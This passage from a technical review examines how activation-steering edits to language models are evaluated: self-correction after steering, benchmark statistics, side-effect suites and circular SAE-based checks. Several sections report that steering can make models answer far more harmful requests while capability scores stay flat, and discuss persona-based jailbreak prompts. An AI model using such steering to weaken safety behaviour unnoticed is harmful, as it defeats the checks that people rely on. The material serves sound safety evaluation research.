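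McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday tasks, such as how to organise a closet. During each reply, they added the decoder direction of an unrelated SAE latent at every token. A judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each reply wherever the model explicitly started again and scored each attempt out of 100. They set the strength separately for each latent, aiming for an average score of 30 on first attempts.

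Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and in 3.8% of all replies the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models improved in this way less than 1% of the time. None of 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. In one example, the model had to explain probability while steering pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly correct explanation. The second attempt scored 75, up from 0 for the first, although it still contained a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

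The effect does not depend on SAEs, since vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%. Steering strength does matter, because weak steering causes no drift to correct and strong steering reduces the text to repetition.

#### Whether the model detects the edit

Off-topic text alone can trigger the restarts seen in ESR, so the model may not be detecting an abnormal activation. McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered, off-topic replies and gave them to the unsteered model as the start of its own reply. This model had no edit to detect, but it still restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of its corrections improved the answer.

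On the same prompts, the steered model restarted only 2–3% of the time, and about half of its corrections helped. The difference in restart rates is less reliable because the selection favoured prompts on which the steered model had not corrected itself early. The steered model's overall rate of 7.4% falls within the unsteered model's range.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the recovery after the restart. In 447 successful episodes, the corrected text had an average relevance score of 54.5. When they instead supplied an on-topic opening of the same length and let the steered model continue, the score was 30.4, compared with 8.7 with no opening. Some of the remaining gap may be a selection effect, because they chose the episodes for having improved but did not filter the other continuations.

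McKenzie and colleagues also found some evidence of an internal contribution. They identified 26 latents whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic replies. Setting these latents to zero cut the restart rate by a quarter, while zeroing random latents with similar activity did not reduce it.

#### What fluent output can establish

After a successful restart, the text is fluent and on topic, but the steering vector that pushed the first half of the reply off topic is still present in the activations. Fluent output therefore doesn't prove that the internal state is natural. The activity of the 26 latents also stayed elevated, at 4.4 times the level in ordinary replies during the off-topic part and 2.1 times that level after the correction.

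A judge of fluency alone might find nothing wrong in either half, since a paragraph about body positions can be good English. Similarly, methods that correct activations with a generative model can make steered text more fluent. This is a benefit, but a separate test is needed to tell whether the corrected activations are natural.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because an odd reply can come from odd context alone. The unsteered model also interrupted itself when its reply began with off-topic text.

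ESR is rare, and these experiments count only corrections that the model puts into words. McKenzie and colleagues also tried using a judge to find silent recoveries, but it was unreliable. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 to replies that the judge had rated 8 or more out of 10 for recovery, and some of those replies had never gone off topic. It is therefore unknown how often models recover silently. Earlier work that McKenzie and colleagues cite found a related kind of silent compensation, the "Hydra effect", in which later layers make up for the removal of an earlier one. When this happens, the output may look normal because the model is computing in an unusual way.

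## Capability benchmarks and wider side-effect tests

The most common test for side effects is to run a standard benchmark with and without the edit and report the change in score. Popular choices are MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has school-level maths problems. A benchmark measures whether the model still answers correctly, which neither KL divergence nor a fluency rating can measure. However, the change is usually small compared with the scores themselves and is easy to overinterpret.

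### How to read a small change in score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after an edit. The edit makes b = 40 right answers wrong and c = 30 wrong answers right, so the score falls by 10/1,000, or 1 point. The standard error of that change is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √69.9 / 1,000 ≈ 0.84 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6. A fair coin tossed 70 times would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 30 about 28% of the time. So the test gives little evidence that the edit lowers accuracy, but it cannot rule out a loss of 2.5 points.

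The formula requires both runs to use the same questions. If a paper reports only the two scores, say 70% and 69%, readers have to treat them as independent samples, and the standard error rises to about 2.1 points. Reporting b and c more than halves that error without further testing.

These counts also show how much the edit changed. In the example, 70 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although the score moved by only 1 point. If 35 had changed each way, the score would not have moved. To judge whether 70 is a lot, a researcher can count how many answers change when the instructions are slightly reworded, or when a random vector of the same norm replaces the steering vector. If the model samples its answers, some will also change between two runs without any edit.

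An unchanged score should also have a margin of error. If 35 answers go from right to wrong and 35 go from wrong to right, the 95% interval is ±1.6 points, so the test rules out only losses larger than 1.6 points. If answers changed at the same rate, narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 10,800 questions.

A small change in the average score can hide a large loss in one subject. If 1,000 questions cover MMLU's 57 subjects evenly, each subject has 17 or 18 questions. An edit that made the model fail every question in one subject would lower the total score by less than 2 percentage points.

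Multiple-choice scoring also hides some changes. The usual method takes whichever of the four options has the highest logit as the model's answer. Suppose the correct option has a logit of 5 and the others have 3, 2 and 1, which gives the correct option 83% of the probability among the four. If an edit changes the logits to 2.1, 2, 2 and 2, that share falls to 27%, but the answer still counts as correct. An edit that applies only to tokens the model generates cannot affect this kind of test, because the scoring uses the last token of the prompt.

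### Edits that apply only sometimes

One of the more encouraging benchmark results comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They took a model's average activation when it acts as its usual assistant and subtracted its average activation when it plays other characters. The difference gives a direction v, which they used for an edit called activation capping. With v scaled to length one, the edit is

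h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The edit raises the activation's component along v to the threshold τ if it is below τ, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. With τ = 5, for example, a component of 3 becomes 5, and a component of 7 stays at 7.

Lu and colleagues capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the edit on 1,100 prompts that try to get harmful answers by giving the model a different persona, and the rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%. They found no overall loss on four benchmarks:

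- IFEval, with 541 problems on following instructions
- MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 1,400 questions
- GSM8K, with 1,000 questions
- EQ-Bench, with 171 questions on emotional intelligence, which they included because they suspected the edit might weaken such skills.

However, Lu and colleagues used the same four benchmarks to choose the layers and the threshold. They tried many combinations, added up the percentage changes on the benchmarks, and looked for the best trade-off between this total and the rate of harmful responses. The check is therefore partly circular. Suppose 40 settings each truly lowered the score by 1 point, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.84 points. The best-looking setting would then appear, on average, to raise the score by about 0.8 points. Testing the chosen setting on new questions would remove this bias. Adding up the changes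 also lets a gain on one benchmark offset a loss on another.

The choice of tasks may favour capping. Lu and colleagues found that coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks keep a model close to its usual persona, so the cap probably intervenes little on most of these benchmarks. Side effects are more likely in harmless role-play and fiction, where the user wants the model to leave that persona, so a creative-writing test would be a useful addition.

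Papers that test a conditional edit should report how often its condition was met during the benchmark, because the edit changes nothing when the condition isn't met. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares constant steering towards honesty with two methods that act only when an activation's component along the honesty direction, ρ, is below a boundary m. StTP moves the component to a fixed target, while StMP adds 2α(m − ρ), so the size of its edit depends on how far the component is below m.

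Constant steering, at the strength chosen for its effect on honesty, lowered scores on MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval (a test of open-ended instruction following). StMP preserved capability best. StTP preserved it on Qwen3.6-27B but not on Llama-3.3-70B, where activations from ordinary benchmark questions fell near or below the boundary, which triggered the edit.

The formulas help explain why this hurt StTP more. At the chosen setting on Llama, StTP's target was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest responses, and StTP moved a token just below the boundary all the way to that target. With StMP at α = 4, a token 0.1 below the boundary moves by only 0.8.

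StMP also had less of the intended effect. When prompted to deceive, Llama scored 24 out of 100 for honesty without steering, 62 with StMP, 75 with constant steering and 77 with StTP. Some of StMP's advantage on the benchmarks may therefore come from weaker steering. Coherence ratings were between 87 and 89 for all three methods, so they did not reflect the differences in capability.

### Stable capability with worse safety

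Steering can make a model less safe without noticeably lowering its capability benchmark scores. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards or away from various behaviours. Some of this steering made the models much more likely to answer harmful requests, but the paper describes performance on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, as "virtually unchanged".

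For three of the six models, MMLU scores changed little, by at most 0.5, 1.5 and 3.2 points. Yet in one of the three, Qwen2.5-14B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by tens of percentage points in some tests, which anyone checking only MMLU would have missed.

The description does not fit the other three models as well:

- Llama-2-7B lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points in all six steered settings.
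- Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 3.2 points below its unsteered score to 12.3 above. Its unsteered score of 46.1 was far below the 66.6 of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, so the test may partly have measured something other than knowledge, such as whether the model answered in the expected format.
- Gemma-7B scored 22.0 in every setting. Guessing among four options would give 25, so this score had no room to show a loss.

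The TriviaQA scores are also suspicious, because each of four models had the same score to one decimal place in every setting. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the same edits moved the MMLU score by as much as 12 points. It seems more likely that the edits did not reach the scored TriviaQA answers than that they had no effect on factual recall. Counting how many answers changed would help settle this.

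Other side-effect checks are narrower still. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, steer a model to rely on a supplied document when it contradicts what the model learned in training. They check for side effects on questions where the document and the model's learned knowledge agree. This is a sensible test of whether the edit harms similar cases that need no correction, but it doesn't measure effects on maths, refusals or writing.

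### SteerScope

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduces SteerScope, a test suite that provides the broadest comparison of steering methods so far. It covers 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the methods are baselines that do not edit activations, two based on prompting and two on fine-tuning. Most methods learn from 72 pairs of replies for each of 500 concepts, with one reply expressing the concept and the other avoiding it.

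SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is the intended effect, for which the suite uses AxBench's concept rating, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects:

- *Language and instructions*: fluency, relevance to the question, and IFEval.
- *Knowledge and reasoning*: MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), and the easiest level of MATH (competition maths).
- *Safety and reliability*: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), two measures of social bias, the share of harmful requests the model answers, and the share of harmless requests it refuses.

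The remaining three metrics measure how well steering carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much the result depends on the choice of training examples.

#### How the composite works

For each side effect, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* subtracts the steered score from the unsteered one, reversing the sign where a lower score is better, and divides by the metric's range. It then averages the results over concepts to get D_j for each metric j, and gives all eleven metrics equal weight:

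composite = (1/11) Σ D_j

A composite of 0.10 means that the eleven metrics lost an average of 10% of their ranges. The loss could be 10% on every metric, or 55% on two and zero on the other nine.

Losses and gains can also cancel in the composite. Suppose steering makes a model more compliant, so that it answers 20 percentage points more of the harmful requests and refuses 20 points fewer of the harmless ones. The composite stays the same even though the model has become more dangerous, so the separate metrics are needed as well. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports them and finds that the ranking of methods depends on the metric. Refusals of harmless requests had weak or negative correlations with most of the other metrics.

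#### The comparison with prompting

The suite tests adjustable methods at up to 14 strengths and plots the composite side effect against the intended effect. Stronger steering generally expressed the concept more and caused more side effects. In the main prompting baseline, another language model writes a short prompt for each concept. No activation method, at any strength, expressed the concept more clearly than this baseline without a larger composite side effect.

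The strongest activation method, A-PSR, can produce more of a concept than prompting does, but with larger side effects. A-PSR is the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token steering that acts at every layer. On a subset of 50 concepts, it raised concept expression by 1.31 on the smaller model and 1.41 on the larger one, compared with 0.96 and 1.08 for prompting. Its composite side effects over the full set of concepts were 0.11 and 0.12.

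The result of the comparison with prompting hardly depends on weighting the metrics equally. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* recalculates the composite with a million random sets of weights and checks whether any other method beats prompting on both the intended effect and the composite. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no other method did so in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, these figures fell to 89% and 92%, so someone who cares about only one or two kinds of side effect might find a better method than prompting.

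The results cover only two models, both from one family, and concepts from a list of SAE latents. Methods that edit a single layer use layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one, so comparing the two sizes also compares depths. The measure of the intended effect and two of the side effects rely on ratings from GPT-4o mini. In an earlier validation of the same rating scheme, GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's, about the same as between one person's and another's.

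#### When a side effect is an improvement

On the smaller model, weak steering with some vectors raised accuracy on MMLU, an unrelated benchmark, but steering in the opposite direction gave no gain or lowered accuracy. This suggests that the concept itself affected performance, since a generic disturbance should lower accuracy similarly in both directions.

Testing both directions makes it possible to separate the two effects. If Δ(α) is the change in score at strength α, then

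directional part = (Δ(α) − Δ(−α)) / 2

shared part = (Δ(α) + Δ(−α)) / 2

For example, if the score rises by 0.5 points at α and falls by 1.5 at −α, the directional part is a gain of 1 point and the shared part is a loss of 0.5. A test at α alone would show only the 0.5-point improvement, not the shared loss.

#### Prompts in other languages

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* also tests "out-of-distribution" prompts. Here the phrase describes the prompts rather than the activations: they are in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, while each method's strength was chosen on English prompts. The table gives results for five methods on the smaller model, each compared with the unsteered model in the same language. HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept, and FLAS uses a separate network to move the activation in several small steps.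 All the scales run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
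| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

For most methods, the intended effect carried over to the other languages, but the side effects grew. On the smaller model, 13 methods worked well enough in English to compare. Relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for 11 of them, and fluency fell more for 9. On the larger model, the figures were 14 and 10 out of 15. With a simple difference in means on the smaller model, both losses were more than twice as large as in English. A side-effect test in English can therefore seriously understate the damage in other languages, even when the steering appears to work equally well.

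Results also depend on which training examples are used. When *Does Steering Break Your Model?* built difference-in-means vectors for the smaller model from five samples of 24 examples, the average gain in the combined AxBench score was 0.03, with a typical standard deviation of 0.04 between samples. For A-PSR, the gain was 0.63 and the standard deviation was 0.12. If a method's benefit varies this much with the sample, its side effects may too, so a result for one vector should not be generalized to the whole method.

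### How steering one behaviour affects others

Benchmarks cover only the abilities that their designers thought to test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* tests for side effects more systematically, using 67 behaviours that include concision, thoroughness, showing initiative and detecting harmful intent. The paper uses Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

For each behaviour i, the procedure is:

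1. Build a difference-in-means vector and check that it changes behaviour i as intended. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model passed.
2. Find the widest range of strengths at which the text does not break down.
3. Generate four replies at each of five strengths in that range, for 96 prompts of six kinds, from coding problems to borderline harmful requests.
4. Have a separate language model rate every reply on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4.
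5. For each behaviour j, fit a straight line to its rating against the steering strength, and average the slopes over the prompts.

The average slope is the entry M_ij in a table of cross-effects. The full table takes about 128,000 replies per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the cross-effects were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect over the whole range of strengths was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, whereas random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007. The text remained usable at these strengths, so a check for broken text would have missed the changes.

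Many of these side effects follow a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, which accounted for about 64% of the variance in the table in each model. Steering towards initiative, for example, also tends to produce longer explanations. But reply length explained at most 19% of the cross-effects, and about half of the significant ones hardly changed when this trade-off was removed, so testing for verbosity is useful but not sufficient.

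#### Why similar directions do not predict side effects

The similarity of two steering vectors is a poor predictor of side effects. The best of several similarity measures explained 23% of the variance, and plain cosine similarity explained at most 19%.

This is partly because side effects can be asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so for these pairs a prediction based on it will be wrong for one of the two effects.

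Studies disagree about whether similarity works better for safety. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its effect on refusals. Li and colleagues found that overlap with a refusal direction strongly predicted how steering changed compliance with harmful requests in most of their models. The two papers used different models, behaviours and prompts, so both results could be right. Either way, a low similarity is not enough evidence to skip a safety test.

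*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* proposes a better forecast, which needs only replies from the unsteered model. It fits a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer, and a probe r_j that predicts the rating for behaviour j from the later activations. The forecast for the effect of steering i on j is

(W v_i) · r_j

Swapping i and j gives a different number, so the forecast can be asymmetric. For the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, while two halves of the measurements correlated at 0.79 to 0.91. The forecast could help researchers decide which behaviours to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace the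 tests.

### What an unchanged score supports

If a benchmark score doesn't change under an intervention, the average drop in performance on those tasks is probably smaller than the margin of error for the strength and tokens tested. This evidence is stronger if the researcher chose the strength on other data, checked that the edit was active during the test, and used the strength that produces the intended effect. The result doesn't extend to higher strengths, or to languages and behaviours that the benchmark doesn't cover.

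An unchanged benchmark score also does not show that the edited activations are natural. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the correct option the highest logit, and many different internal states can produce that result. A large edit along a direction that the later layers ignore would change neither the benchmark scores nor the KL divergence.

A lower score is not evidence of an unnatural state either. One of the prompting baselines in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tells the model to include the concept in its answer even if it makes no sense there. In English, this prompt lowered the relevance of replies by 0.30 points out of 2 on the smaller model and by 0.51 on the larger one, where A-PSR lowered it by only 0.20. Yet the prompt edited no activations, so every internal state came from the unedited model reading text.

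## When the same dictionary makes and checks the edit

Researchers often build an edit from an SAE's latents and then cite the same SAE's scores as evidence that the edited activation is natural. This check is circular, because the way the researcher built the edit largely explains its good scores. How much this matters depends on the stage at which the researcher used the SAE and on what else they measured.

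### A worked example

Suppose activations have five coordinates, and an SAE has four latents whose decoder directions are the first four axes. Its encoder outputs the first four coordinates. On natural text, latents 1 and 2 fire together at 5 half the time, and latents 3 and 4 do so the other half. The fifth coordinate is either 1 or −1, and the SAE doesn't reconstruct it. The natural activations are (5, 5, 0, 0, ±1) and (0, 0, 5, 5, ±1), each with an L0 of 2 and a reconstruction error of length 1.

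A researcher now sets latents 1 and 3 to 5, sets the others to zero, and decodes. The result is (5, 0, 5, 0, 0). Encoding it returns the same two latents, so L0 is 2, as in natural data. The error is 0, below the natural error. But latents 1 and 3 never fire together on natural text, and the nearest natural activation is √(5² + 5² + 1²) ≈ 7.1 away.

A test that also flags unusually low errors would catch this edit, but not the common variant in which the researcher adds the original reconstruction error back. Starting from (5, 5, 0, 0, 1), the researcher switches latent 2 off, sets latent 3 to 5, and restores the error of 1 in the fifth coordinate. The result, (5, 0, 5, 0, 1), has an L0 of 2 and an error of 1, but it is still about 7.1 from the nearest natural activation.

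| Activation | L0 | Error | Distance to nearest natural activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural: (5, 5, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Latents 1 and 3 decoded: (5, 0, 5, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 7.1 |
| The same with the error added back: (5, 0, 5, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 7.1 |
| Fifth coordinate pushed to 8: (5, 5, 0, 0, 8) | 2 | 8 | 7.0 |

More refined versions of the scores also fail to distinguish the edited activation from a natural one. The edited activation in the third row is as far from the mean as a natural one, so its relative error is the same too. The energy score of Suresh and colleagues weights each latent by how rarely it fires. Here every latent fires half the time, so every weight is zero and the two activations again score the same.

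The general argument takes two lines. Let E be the encoder, D the decoder, z′ the latents that the researcher has chosen, and e the original reconstruction error, so that the edited activation is h′ = D(z′) + e. If the encoder reads the chosen latents back, meaning E(h′) = z′, then

L0(h′) = the number of non-zero entries in z′

h′ − D(E(h′)) = e

The first score depends only on the researcher's choice and the second only on the unedited activation, so neither depends on whether any text produces h′.

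### Encoders that do not invert their decoders

In practice E(h′) rarely equals z′ exactly, so the result is not completely fixed in advance. There are three main reasons.

The first is overlap between latents. Decoding one latent also raises the input to any latent with a similar direction, so a latent that the researcher set to zero may fire. Such overlap is normal. For the latents that Duan sampled, the average absolute cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its closest neighbours ranged from 0.18 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.39 in GPT-2 small.

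Thresholds have the opposite effect. If a latent fires only above 2 and the researcher sets it to 1, the encoder returns zero for it, and the missing 1 counts as reconstruction error.

The sparsity penalty in standard SAE training causes shrinkage. For a single latent with true strength x, the value f that minimises (x − f)² + λf is x − λ/2. With λ = 1, a latent decoded at 5 is re-encoded as 4.5, an error of 0.5. Shrinkage also affects natural activations, so this error hardly helps distinguish them from edited ones.

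Because of these imperfections, an edit built from an SAE's latents can fail that SAE's own test. If many latents appear that the researcher did not request, or the error rises sharply, the encoder cannot recover the requested combination. Such a failure is informative because edits built this way are likely to pass, but a pass is weak evidence because it is likely for good and bad edits alike.

### What a trained dictionary does tell

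The SAE was trained only on natural activations, so its scores do contain information about them, as the last row of the table shows. That edit pushes the fifth coordinate to 8 without using the SAE. It lies 7.0 from the nearest natural activation, slightly closer than the edits made from latents, but its error is 8 instead of 1, so the SAE flags it. A good SAE score is therefore stronger evidence that an edit is in distribution when the edit was made without the SAE, for example from a difference in means, than when it was decoded from the SAE's latents.

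The objection is weaker for edits built from latents because the SAE's training loss penalizes error and the number of active latents on the training activations. It does not penalize a dictionary that can also represent combinations which never occur. The SAE in the example reconstructs all its training data as well as its four latents allow, but it represents latents 1 and 3 together just as well as latents 1 and 2.

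A researcher can recover some of the missing information by running the SAE on natural text and counting which latents fire together. To forecast side effects, Duan computes the share of contexts where latent i fires in which latent j fires too. In the example this share is zero for latents 1 and 3, which would expose the edit. The method is harder to use with a real dictionary, because an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and many harmless pairs will be missing from any sample by chance. A combination of three latents can also be unnatural even when every pair in it is common. Still, these counts are a better use of the SAE than L0, because they test the researcher's choice of latents.

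### Degrees of dependence

SAEs can enter a study in several places, and few studies are circular from beginning to end. From the most to the least serious, the main forms of dependence are:

- *The same SAE builds the edited activation and scores it.* The scores are then nearly fixed in advance, as in the worked example.
- *The SAE's scores select the latents or the steering strength.* The result could have gone either way at each setting, but the researcher reports the setting where it went well. If a bad edit passes a check 20% of the time and ten settings behave independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.
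- *The study counts side effects only in SAE latents.* The count can come out badly, so it is a real test, but it misses any change that the dictionary does not represent.
- *The test concepts come from the SAE's own list.* Every concept then has a latent that supposedly matches it, which may favour the SAE over other methods. The outcome can still be independent if something else judges it.
- *A second SAE does the scoring, but shares the first one's training data and objective.* This guards against accidents of one training run. It does not guard against faults that the shared objective produces in both.

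A study can have any of these and still contain good independent evidence, so "circular" applies to a particular claim and the check behind it. Four lines of work on SAE steering show how circular checks and independent evidence can be mixed.

### Effects measured in generated text

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use an SAE to measure what steering does and then to design better vectors. For Gemma-2-2B, they:

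1. steered the model at layer 12 and let it write short texts;
2. fed the texts back through the model and averaged the latents of a 16,384-latent SAE at that layer;
3. subtracted the averages for unsteered texts, which gives a vector y of changes, one for each latent;
4. repeated this for 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear rule, ŷ = xM + b, that predicts the changes from the steering vector x;
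5. used the rule to find a vector that raises one chosen latent.

For the last step they take the column M_j that belongs to the chosen latent j and subtract a term for the changes that steering tends to cause whatever the vector:

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The method depends heavily on SAEs. The same SAE defines the targets and measures the effects, and the 50,000 training vectors are decoder directions from a larger SAE of the same family at the same layer. The method can target only concepts for which the measuring SAE has a latent. On Gemma-2-9B no latent fired only on London, so Chalnev and colleagues had to combine three latents, for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

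However, the latents in step 2 come from text that the steered model wrote, not from the edited activation, so steering along a latent's direction does not always raise that latent. For example, one latent fires on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years, and the latents that increased most were number latents and very common ones, not the month latent. An SAE score of the edited activation would probably have shown the month latent strongly active.

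For the final evaluation, Chalnev and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the texts for coherence and for whether they discussed the target topic, then scaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them. At each method's best strength, the average over nine topics was 0.36 for their vectors, 0.22 for a difference in means and 0.13 for plain decoder directions. They also set the training strengths without using the dictionary, by scaling each vector until it raised the model's loss by 0.5. The claim that the method steers better is therefore not circular, but they did not separately test whether the steered activations are natural.

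The outside judge may also have been flawed. Steering with only the subtracted term, −Mb, raised the coherence rating from 0.64 to 0.72, whereas random vectors never improved it. Chalnev and colleagues noticed that the same term filled the texts with proper nouns, and suggest that the judge may have given higher ratings for these rather than for better writing. Comparing against random vectors and reading the texts are useful precautions with a judge too.

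### Side effects counted in latents

Duan's forecasts of steering side effects depend on SAEs in a different way. Spread counts the latents that steering disturbs, but only within a fixed panel of frequently active latents in a later SAE. It therefore misses changes that the later SAE cannot represent or that appear only in rare latents. Duan lists the reliance on a later SAE as a limitation. But the measured spread does not follow automatically from how the edit was made, because a different SAE does the counting and the edit first passes through one to four layers, depending on the model.

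Duan also measured stability, which needs no SAE. For each context, Duan computed the cosine between the change that steering causes in the model's logits and the average change over all contexts. Steering with a stable latent pushes the logits in the same direction in every context. Duan included randomly chosen latents in the tests as a control.

The two measures agreed in GPT-2 small, where latents forecast to be clean also had higher stability (0.61) than those forecast to be messy (0.54). Only stability clearly improved in Pythia-70M, and only the SAE-based count clearly improved in the two larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B, stability was 0.22 for clean latents and 0.21 for messy ones, a difference that could be chance. The two measures can differ because stability and spread are different properties, but for the larger models the evidence of fewer side effects comes only from the SAE.

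Duan repeated the Llama experiment with dictionaries four times as wide. Spread and stability remained about as predictable as before, but choosing latents by the forecast now helped only with stability. It no longer reduced the number of disturbed latents, which had been the clear result with the narrower dictionaries. The cause is uncertain because changing the dictionary replaced both the latents Duan steered with and the latents Duan counted.

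### One dictionary from design to monitoring

The closest of the four to a closed loop is Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. The method describes a set of texts by how often each latent fires on it, and looks for an edit that brings the firing rates close to those of a target set. For one latent that fires at rate p on one set and q on the other, the distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

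j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is the amount of information that one firing of the latent gives about which set an activation came from. The method adds the divergences of all latents.

The method takes the firing rates and the decoder directions that make up the steering vector from a single SAE. It uses the same SAE to predict the vector's effect, by decoding the change and encoding it again, to limit how far the edit may stray from a reference set of texts, and to monitor the result at the steered layer. A drop in divergence from the target at that layer mainly confirms that the method's approximations work, since the method selects the vector to reduce that divergence.

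The divergence also misses unnatural combinations, because it is computed for each latent separately. In the five-dimensional example, suppose half of the edited activations have latents 1 and 3 active and the other half have latents 2 and 4 active. Every latent still fires half the time, as on natural text, so the total divergence is zero. Yet every edited activation is about 7.1 from the nearest natural one.

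The limit on straying has a similar gap. To first order, the method predicts that adding a vector v changes latent i's firing rate in proportion to

p_i(1 − p_i)(w_i·v)

where w_i is the latent's encoder direction and p_i its firing rate before the edit. For a latent that never fires on the starting texts, p_i is zero, so the predicted change is zero however hard the edit pushes. But a latent that starts to fire where it never did before is one of the clearest signs that an edit has gone too far. In the main experiment the reference set was also narrow. It consisted of the seven sets of questions that served as steering targets, so the limit measured distance from questions about policy debates and not from language in general.

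Other parts of the study provide independent evidence. Morise also measured the divergence at four later layers, each with its own SAE, and found the minimum at similar steering strengths. That result depends on how the model's own layers pass the edit on. In the main test of behaviour, Morise prompted the model for a question about a given topic and used steering to set the type, such as a question about causes or evidence. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged the type of question and its fluency, so the evidence that steering changes the type comes from outside the SAE. Morise also compared steering with prompting and repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B with public SAEs, where steering beat prompting for five of the seven types.

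That support has two weaknesses unrelated to the SAE. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, had also filtered the example texts that defined each type, so any quirk in how it sorts questions became part of the target and then raised the score. Morise also reports the best of 34 combinations of strength and limit for each type, chosen by the same ratings, whereas the prompt had only one attempt. A different judge and a new set of topics would remove both problems.

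In a separate safety experiment, Morise built the steering vector from texts that were also in the SAE's training data. This overlap could make the SAE fit those texts better than new ones, but the effect is probably small because they made up only about 0.6% of the data.

### Concepts from the dictionary's own list

*AxBench* takes its 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE latents with automatically written descriptions, so each concept has a latent that is supposed to match it. This could favour SAEs, since the benchmark never tests a concept that the dictionary lacks.

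SAE steering still averaged only 0.165 on the language-model judge's combined score, compared with 0.239 for a difference in means and 0.894 for prompting. The shared list did not decide the result, and it may even have hurt the SAEs. The descriptions summarise the text on which a latent fires, which can differ from the effect of steering with it, as with the latent for months. *AxBench* attributes part of the poor result to the descriptions' tendency to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

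In the benchmark, using labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept improved detection but not steering. The chance that a passage with the concept scored above one without it rose from 70% to 92%, while the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) filters latents by their effect on the output and reports nearly three times the SAE steering score in *AxBench*. With this filter, SAEs did best among the methods that edit activations at one of the two layers tested. How well SAE steering performs therefore depends heavily on which latents are tested. Filtering is legitimate when it is part of the method, but a comparison is fair only if it scores the other methods on the same concepts that remain after filtering.

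*Steering LLMs?* replaces the automatic descriptions with tags that people gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It matches each tag to the latent whose firing best predicts it, drops latents with a low output score, and keeps the 50 best pairs. The labels no longer come from the SAE, but the selection still depends on it, because the test excludes tags without a good latent. The result shows how well SAEs steer towards concepts that they represent well, but not how many such concepts there are.

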